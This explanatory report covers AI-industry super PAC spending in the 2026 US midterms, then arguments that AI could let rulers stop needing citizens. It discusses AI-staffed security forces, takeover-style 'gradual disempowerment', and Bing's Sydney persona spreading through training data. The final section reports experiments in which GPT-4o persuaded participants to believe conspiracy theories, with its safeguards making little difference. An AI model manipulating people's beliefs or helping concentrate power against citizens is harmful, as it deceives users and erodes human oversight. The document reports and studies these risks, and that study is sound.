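| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one federal framework that overrides state laws | Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans), Building the Future (for data centres) |
| Public First | Anthropic's staff, and a nonprofit that need not name its donors | Stronger safeguards | Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
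| Meta's committees | Meta | Fewer state rules on AI and technology | American Technology Excellence Project, and a separate committee for California |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, shows that Andreessen and Horowitz, co-founders of a venture capital firm, each gave the network $25 million. Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife together gave another $25 million. The donors modelled the network on Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish critics.

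A network with a separate arm for each party can make opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Public First started later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and five other employees gave about $2.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to the parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be used to influence candidates' elections (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators and block dangerous models. Critics suspect that these policies would also help its business.

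Meta concentrated on state politics. It put $65 million into its two committees to counter what it considered a flood of burdensome AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). A veteran Republican operative and a Democratic consulting firm run the national committee, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025).

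### The Bores race

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two national networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $13 million for him. Other counts are higher because they include more groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts all pro-safety spending on Bores at $19 million.

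Bores lost in June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had helped defeat a politician it wanted to punish, but this did little for its policy goals because Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

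It is hard to tell whether the attack ads made any difference, because observers had expected Lasher to win and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The Intercept he thought all the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 per persuaded voter can't hold at this scale. At that price, $8 million would have turned 80,000 people against Bores, which is not believable in one House primary. Ads must become much less effective once voters have seen the first few dozen.

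Leading the Future did not celebrate. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, cites a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way.

### Delaware companies and undisclosed donors

Super PACs must report their donors and whom they pay. The public can therefore see which firms make the ads and check whether any also work for a candidate, which matters because super PACs are not allowed to coordinate with candidates.

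On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election spending, complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big were evading this rule. Each super PAC had paid almost all its money to a single company set up shortly after it was, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The watchdog argues that these are shell companies, which pass the money on to the real suppliers to keep the suppliers' names out of the filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. The two companies had received over $10 million by early May. The Intercept found that more than $30 million had gone through new Delaware companies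 by late October.

These allegations were still unresolved when people voted, and they may remain so for a long time. According to NOTUS, the commission had by May gone more than a year without the four members it needs to investigate or penalise anyone, and it had a backlog of hundreds of cases.

Public First's pro-regulation super PACs take money from a nonprofit whose donors are mostly secret, whereas Leading the Future's filings name the people who funded its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the nonprofit's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose money was not supposed to influence elections. Someone else must therefore have paid for the nonprofit's contributions to the super PACs. The restriction on Anthropic's gift may also matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that gets $40 million for public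 education can spend its other money on campaigns. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit with secret donors.

### How the candidates did

The table shows the main close races where the two national networks spent money. The sums and results come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Vote shares are from the day after the election.

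| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
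| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

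The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other close general election. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent, Darline Graham, over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". The total spent on Graham in White's tracker later rose to $5.2 million.

A candidate's party predicts these results better than which network backed the candidate. Only one of the six Republicans the networks supported won, while Moskowitz and Evans's Democratic opponent both won. A third AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans in the Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, and all four lost.

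Republicans had a terrible year overall. Democrats won control of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). The money may have narrowed Graham's loss, and the nickname may have widened it. To find out, one would have to compare AI-backed Republicans with Republicans who ran in similar seats without AI money.

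### Separating AI money from crypto money

The most widely quoted verdict on the election combines crypto and AI groups, which White counted as spending $250 million. The side these groups backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. In those races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

Most of that was crypto money, over $170 million according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Crypto groups spent about $64 million of it on the Ohio Senate race, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. That race accounts for about 86% of the $74.7 million. It shows that an industry can spend heavily on one seat and still lose, but it is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

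The same mixture explains an apparent contradiction about strategy. White writes that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, while Sledge found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Both can be right. Election-night totals from White, in *Election results*, make it possible to get most of the way from one figure to the other:

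| What is counted | Spent on close general-election races | Total spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto and AI, general election only | $92.4 million | $112 million | 82% |
| Crypto and AI, with primaries | $92.4 million | $250 million | 37% |
| AI only, with primaries | About $9 million | $79 million | About 12% |
| AI only, up to late October (The Intercept) | About $3 million | About $60 million | 5% |

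The $9 million is the $92.4 million minus crypto's part. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $83 million on general-election races that were competitive or where they backed the underdog. The $83 million is a rough figure because it includes some underdogs in less competitive seats and dates from ten days after the $92.4 million. The last two rows differ mainly because of timing. Leading the Future's committee for pro-data-centre candidates only began running ads in mid-October, and the South Carolina spending also came late. White and Sledge may also have classed some seats differently.

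AI groups therefore mostly stayed out of the races that decided control of Congress. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, although it had $34 million in the bank. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take people's jobs. If that is why the groups held back, public opinion limited their spending before anyone voted.

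### Did voters punish the industry?

Democrats clearly thought that attacking Big Tech would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran ads against Big Tech, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns spent an estimated $60 million on the ads. Tech Oversight campaigns against Big Tech, so it has an interest in calling the message a success. Its best argument is that campaigns usually test a message before spending that much on it.

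But a message can be popular without deciding anyone's vote. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other. Many voters who disliked AI probably based their votes on prices or President Trump. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks AI mattered more and that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

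The local votes on data centres are better evidence, because the measures were directly about the industry and carried no party label. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). People living near a proposed site can judge the noise and the electricity bills without relying on an AI company for information. They would find it much harder to judge a secret contract or a clause in a federal bill.

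These results count against the claim that AI owners can already buy elections. Their money failed in the most visible contests, and in some of them the other side used it as a campaign argument. But these elections were a limited test because the industry was divided. Each network faced a rich opponent with a reason to publicise what it was doing, and in Florida's 25th District, AI money backed both sides.

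The owners also spent very little compared with what they have. At their current rate, the four largest cloud companies spend $79 million on buildings and chips in under an hour. Judging by Ohio, much more money would not necessarily have helped, at least where voters were already paying attention.

### What the industry says about its results

The two industries have described their results very differently. A Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. Spending a little on candidates who are sure to win raises that rate. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

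According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That is true of South Carolina, but it leaves out Public First's losses in Florida and Alabama, and that much of its support comes from an AI company.

### Influence that doesn't depend on winning

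Donors may care more about how everyone in office behaves than about which candidates win, in which case counting wins is a poor measure of their success. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message is that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First signals that it will help such people.

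A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill might believe, to use invented numbers, that there is a one in ten chance a super PAC would spend millions against her, and that this would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower her chance by two points on average. If few of her voters would notice the bill, that may be enough to deter her, and no record would show that money had stopped it. This is why a network could gain something from attacking Bores even if the attack had no effect on his race.

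The threat also depends on people believing that the attacks work. Bores came second in a crowded field, and Andrews won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). After 2026, some politicians may see an attack from an AI company as free publicity.

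Money for safe seats makes more sense as a way to buy access, because a member of Congress who is almost certain to be there in January is more useful to a donor than one who might lose. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a solidly Democratic New York district. He hardly needed help in November, though much of the super PAC spending on his seat came during the primary, when an incumbent in a safe district faces the only real risk of losing.

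Primaries went much better for both industries than the general election. Crypto and AI groups got what they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money on primaries, according to White's election-night totals. Many of their candidates were favourites anyway, but even in competitive primaries, about 63% of crypto's money backed winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and voters can't use party labels to choose between the candidates.

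State legislative races get even less attention. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature, as the industry tried to get ahead of new rules on AI and data centres. Some of the most important AI bills begin there, so a donor who failed to get Graham into the US Senate might gain more from a few of these seats.

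### Lobbying and the fate of AI bills

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's most productive spending came before the midterm campaign, when it gave millions of dollars for President Trump's inauguration. The watchdog thinks these gifts produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. It counts over $180 million in later gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits for 2026.

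Tech Oversight describes some possible returns on this spending. The Republican budget of 2025 included tax breaks for research that the technology industry had spent years lobbying for. Technology companies also paid for most of Trump's $300 million White House ballroom, and the administration later dropped investigations into their practices. Voters had no direct say in any of this. But this sequence does not prove that the gifts caused the decisions, since the administration might have favoured these companies anyway. Both organisations also campaign against this kind of spending.

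In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first state bill to regulate the most advanced AI models because he was concerned that it was too broad and would stifle innovation. Since then, several states have passed laws, with Anthropic's support, that require AI developers to be more open about their work. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted such laws.

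Leading the Future had received donations of $25 million each, but in November 2026 it was still campaigning for its main goal, a national framework to override state laws. A federal deadlock would hurt it less than it would hurt its opponents, at least in states without AI laws. Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI regulation regardless of how much the super PACs spent.

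The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. The votes of the members it supported in safe seats will test its influence better than the election did. If they vote to override state AI laws more often than similar members who received nothing, that would suggest the money influenced their votes, although the network may have chosen people who already agreed with it.

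## Whether rulers would still need citizens

Companies spend money on campaigns because elections still decide who writes the laws. But some writers expect AI to weaken elections even if nobody deceives the voters. Governments look after citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law. If governments could get most of this from AI instead, citizens could still vote but would have little else to bargain with.

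The governor who gave the road contract to her brother's company needs engineers to approve the road, clerks to release the money, police officers to keep order if people protest, and taxpayers to cover the bill. Any of them can make trouble for her between elections. If software did the engineers', clerks' and officers' work, and a few AI companies paid most of the state's taxes, she would only have to worry about election day.

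Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people keep markets, culture and governments roughly in line with their interests both by acting deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and by being needed. They suspect that being needed matters more but is easy to overlook, because no society has ever managed without its people. Their scenario does not require a coup or an AI system that seeks power.

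### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition could break this cycle. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may decide faster than a rival that waits for human approval, so the rival has to do the same or lose business. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but not for AI. And if young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

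People might still live well on dividends or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have less influence over the economy even if their living standards rise. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods become too expensive for people to buy.

Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a moody persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in other models' training data. A later model from Meta would also behave like Sydney when given a few lines of prompting.

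Many governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this incentive. They also worry that AI could write and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them.

Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. A company that saves money by replacing its workers can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising to make automation popular. The tobacco industry used its money in both ways for decades. Remedies can also create new problems. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people will depend on the government instead of employers, and the government can threaten to cut the payments.

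### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a government funded by AI with one funded by oil. An oil state can get rich without educating its citizens, so it may build little more than the roads and ports it needs to export oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it keeps improving, does not run out, and could eventually replace the people who run the industry. Many parents will always want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay one.

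A government has less financial incentive to keep wages up when less of its revenue comes from taxing them. Suppose wage taxes provide 80% of its revenue. If wages fall by 10%, it loses 8% of its revenue. If wage taxes provide only 10%, the same fall reduces revenue by 1%.

The table adds a third government, which collects as much from wages as the first but has become eight times richer by taxing AI. All three tax wages at 25%.

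| Total revenue | Revenue from wages | Revenue lost if wages fall 10% | Cost of replacing the lost wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion (8%) | $32 billion (32% of revenue) |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion (1%) | $4 billion (4% of revenue) |
| $800 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion (1%) | $32 billion (4% of revenue) |

The third government has little financial reason to protect its workers, but it could compensate them fully with 4% of its revenue, while the first would need almost a third. So AI wealth could make a government less interested in its citizens' welfare but also make it much cheaper to help them.

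The example leaves out many of the ways falling wages can affect a government. An elected government that lets wages fall may lose the next election, whatever happens to its revenue. If wages fall because employers keep more of the money, the government can tax the extra profits. It may also have to spend more on unemployment benefits or the police.

A government that gets nearly all its revenue from AI could still profit from investing in people. Suppose a $1 billion school program raises its graduates' lifetime wages by $5 billion. At a 25% tax rate, the government gets back $1.25 billion, regardless of how much it earns from AI. AI would remove this financial reason to educate people only if it also made education less valuable by doing the graduates' jobs. If the same program raised wages by only $1 billion, the government would get back $250 million and lose money. AI could be worse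 than oil in this respect, because oil can't do a lawyer's job.

### What happened in countries with oil

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross analyzed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and suggested that their governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

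Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. A country may have been autocratic long before it found oil, so comparing it with a democracy that has none can mislead. They followed countries over a much longer period and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of the income. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit.

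If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who collects the money from AI. A government that failed to tax AI companies would still need its citizens' taxes. But it might also have to please the companies, since they would be much richer than anyone else.

Norway is the usual counterexample. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

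This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway is only a partial test, because no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with 75% for Saudi Arabia, and most Norwegian adults still do work that someone needs.

Autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to describe most of Oman's citizens as living in abject poverty.

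Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. This supports the view that rulers look after people who can threaten them. It also means Oman would be a poor guide to a future in which AI could defeat a revolt.

### What wages and jobs show so far

Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, although the share is nearer 55% by other measures. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, so these governments were still far from being funded mainly by the profits of AI companies.

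If labour's share of national income falls, workers will not necessarily become poorer. If the economy doubles while labour's share drops from 60% to 30%, total wages stay the same. But governments then have a stronger reason to listen to whoever earns the other 70%.

High wages would not prove the argument wrong, either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI does part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it. Wages could therefore stay high until shortly before workers lost their bargaining power.

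Forecasts of when this might happen vary widely. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when they were asked about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) considers whether AI will hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and thinks governments should start preparing without knowing which is right.

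### Rapid change and slow elections

Fast AI progress could weaken elections even while the economy still needed workers. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might change society so quickly that elections come too late to have much influence. In its fictional scenario, a company's AI first matches human AI researchers in 2029, and by 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. Americans would have only the 2030 midterms to react before the next presidential election.

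AI hardware is already changing at something like this pace. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about sixfold between U.S. House elections and about fortyfold over a four-year presidential term. A campaign promise about AI could be out of date before the winner finished negotiating the law, even though society changes much more slowly than chip sales.

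Voters do not have to settle everything on election day, since legislatures, courts and regulators work between elections. A late election can also reverse many decisions, but it is much harder to rebuild a civil service after dismissing most of its staff, or to recover powers from a company that runs the government's computer systems.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still overrule it, replace it and change the arrangement. The speed argument is strongest for decisions that would remove those options before anyone had voted on them.

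It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that disempowerment would be gradual. A critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, points out that people would have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem, perhaps with AI's help. Americans will have seven or eight presidential elections in which to object if the change takes 30 years. They may have none if it takes three, but most of the danger would then come from the speed of the change.

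### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains a government. It has to avoid alienating the army and the police, or the communities they come from, because soldiers and police could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

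Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. With 20 officers, it is about 36%. If copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all respond the same way, so the ruler faces one possible refusal instead of a hundred.

Real officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. Identical AI systems could also help citizens, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them everywhere, and no general can promise that an army would do the same. The result depends on who trains the model and whether it serves the law or a particular person.

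Large projects also need many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours argues that leaders who need that many workers must persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. A leader who relied on AI workers would have fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might leak the plan.

This is still mostly a forecast, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A ruler might also hesitate to depend on AI soldiers, because a system that did not reliably do what its makers intended could act against him. But competition between countries could push armies to adopt such systems before anyone had solved that problem. AI that helps police break up protests early would weaken another check on rulers, since protesters often win by persuading the security forces to stand aside.

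The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about fully autonomous weapons, and in that case a company refused. A company's refusal offers some protection, but relying on it moves the power to refuse from thousands of soldiers to a few executives.

### Will adoption be slow?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly than its abilities improve. They treat AI as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without becoming a separate, superintelligent species.

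They distinguish three stages, as the law review site Jotwell explains. Training a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use that tool widely is diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. On this account, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. If so, even a model that could do a clerk's job tomorrow might not replace most clerks for many years, and voters would have time to respond.

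*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people will spend more of their working time controlling AI. But a critique of the essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, notes that this prediction does not cover superintelligent AI, an idea the essay considers incoherent as usually described. The strongest claims about rulers who no longer need citizens depend on AI that can do nearly all human work. Slow adoption would delay that outcome, but it would not rule out such AI.

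This limit has become more important in 2026 because AI models have become much more capable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, and he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like that breaks the pattern. He still argues that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

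Chatbots have spread quickly, but the number of users is a poor measure of how many workers AI can replace. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, while a hospital or a tax office first has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Adoption may also be faster in the parts of government that matter most here. One defence minister can order a whole department to change its software, while thousands of law firms must each decide whether to buy a research tool. The Pentagon quickly replaced most of Anthropic's technology after such an order, although switching suppliers is easier than replacing soldiers.

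Slow adoption gives institutions time to change, but it does not ensure that they will. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reforms to keep working.

### Who would lose, and who would resist?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that human wages could vanish without humanity losing control of the economy. People would still own the companies, land and machines, so the income would go to them. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people.

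This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is weaker against the claim that most people would, because shares and land are much less evenly spread than the ability to work. Even according to the critique, economic power would become highly concentrated, and governments could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens. Its estimate is that, if AI does what its operators intend, extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans, including the elite.

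Voters could prevent much of this by taxing AI wealth while they still have the power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They still have that power today, as the AI industry's defeats in the 2026 elections suggest. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will still influence governments that need nothing else from voters, and the reply partly assumes that they will. *Position* concludes that governments should tax AI wealth before they lose the incentive.

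Taxing AI to pay citizens may not be enough. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI heavily could fall behind countries that did not. Citizens would also depend on whoever controlled the payments. They might be safer if they owned shares in AI companies, since a government can cut a benefit in its next budget but usually has to fight more openly to confiscate property.

Most of today's elites, including media owners, senators and the heads of smaller AI companies, would also have something to lose if one rival took control of everything. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly and could ask reliable AI systems for warnings, so they should be able to avoid a contest that would ruin them all.

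This makes one-man rule less likely, but it does not give ordinary citizens any power. In 1215, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited what he could do to them, but most people in England still had no say in government. A few hundred owners and officials could likewise restrain one another while ignoring everyone else.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to further losses and nothing pushes back. But people would form unions and parties, and countries would respond in different ways. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger job protection and social security, may absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. The workers at risk this time also include highly skilled professionals, who may be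 better at organising than earlier groups were.

His historical examples are less reassuring. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but neither movement had much lasting effect on the spread of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect AI-equipped security forces to make it much harder. Strikes work only if the employer needs the strikers. When American screenwriters walked out in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI, the studios still needed them to write scripts.

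## What could keep power accountable

If employers and governments stopped needing most people's work, citizens would have to rely on their other powers, such as voting, suing and exposing wrongdoing. All of these depend on information, which AI can help rulers distort but can also help citizens find.

### Cheaper checks on politicians

Page describes an optimistic future in which every citizen has an AI agent that serves their interests. The agent could check whether evidence supports a politician's claim and compare the claim with what she said years ago. Today this takes time and expertise. Page expects politicians to make fewer dubious claims once they know voters can verify a claim almost immediately.

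In the case of the road contract, a resident could ask an AI agent to compare every state contract with the register of company owners and list the companies that belong to officials' relatives. A reporter might need weeks to do the same. But the agent can only search records that officials have to publish, so it would miss the paperwork this governor hid.

Residents might also do little if each heard about the contract from their own assistant. In the studies that the International Growth Centre reviewed, informing voters privately had weak effects. A newspaper would probably have to report the agent's discovery before the governor had reason to worry.

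### Trials on conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs, and researchers have tested this most thoroughly on conspiracy theories. In the usual design, a participant describes a conspiracy theory she believes and explains why. An AI model restates the theory in a sentence, and she rates her confidence in it from 0 to 100. She then talks with a chatbot that argues against the theory, and rates her confidence again. A control group discusses something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

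*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two such experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second, participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

Across nine trials, chatbots reportedly reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice what researchers usually call a small effect. Results vary a lot between experiments. Costello and colleagues' second experiment produced an effect of 0.88, while *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.63 for theories about COVID-19. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports 0.38 for theories about the first attempt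 to assassinate Donald Trump and 0.37 for theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

To find out why the chatbots work, Costello and colleagues changed one feature at a time in their first experiment. The chatbot did about as well when participants knew it would try to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. It did much worse when told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, lowering belief by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points.

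Answering a person's own reasons seems to matter more than having a back-and-forth conversation. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant kept about 79% of the effect. But in the assassination studies, a fixed list of information lowered belief by only about one point more than an unrelated chat did, while the chatbot lowered it by about seven points more.

In a trial reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with AI reduced their confidence in those claims, and the people who had been most certain changed the most. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar result for much older falsehoods.

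The best-known trial has problems with its data. In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached a formal warning to a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which had found that AI chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added extra rows to the published dataset, and that the paper and the code used different rules for excluding participants. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives much the same results, which *Science* was still evaluating. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

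The newer trials use new data, and Ballot's team is independent of the original one, so the basic finding looks sound. But researchers recruited these participants and asked them to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Outside a study, someone who likes a conspiracy theory may never ask an assistant to argue against it.

### Why it matters who controls the chatbot

The same technique can also make people believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version had almost the same effect, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more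 positively and came away trusting AI more.

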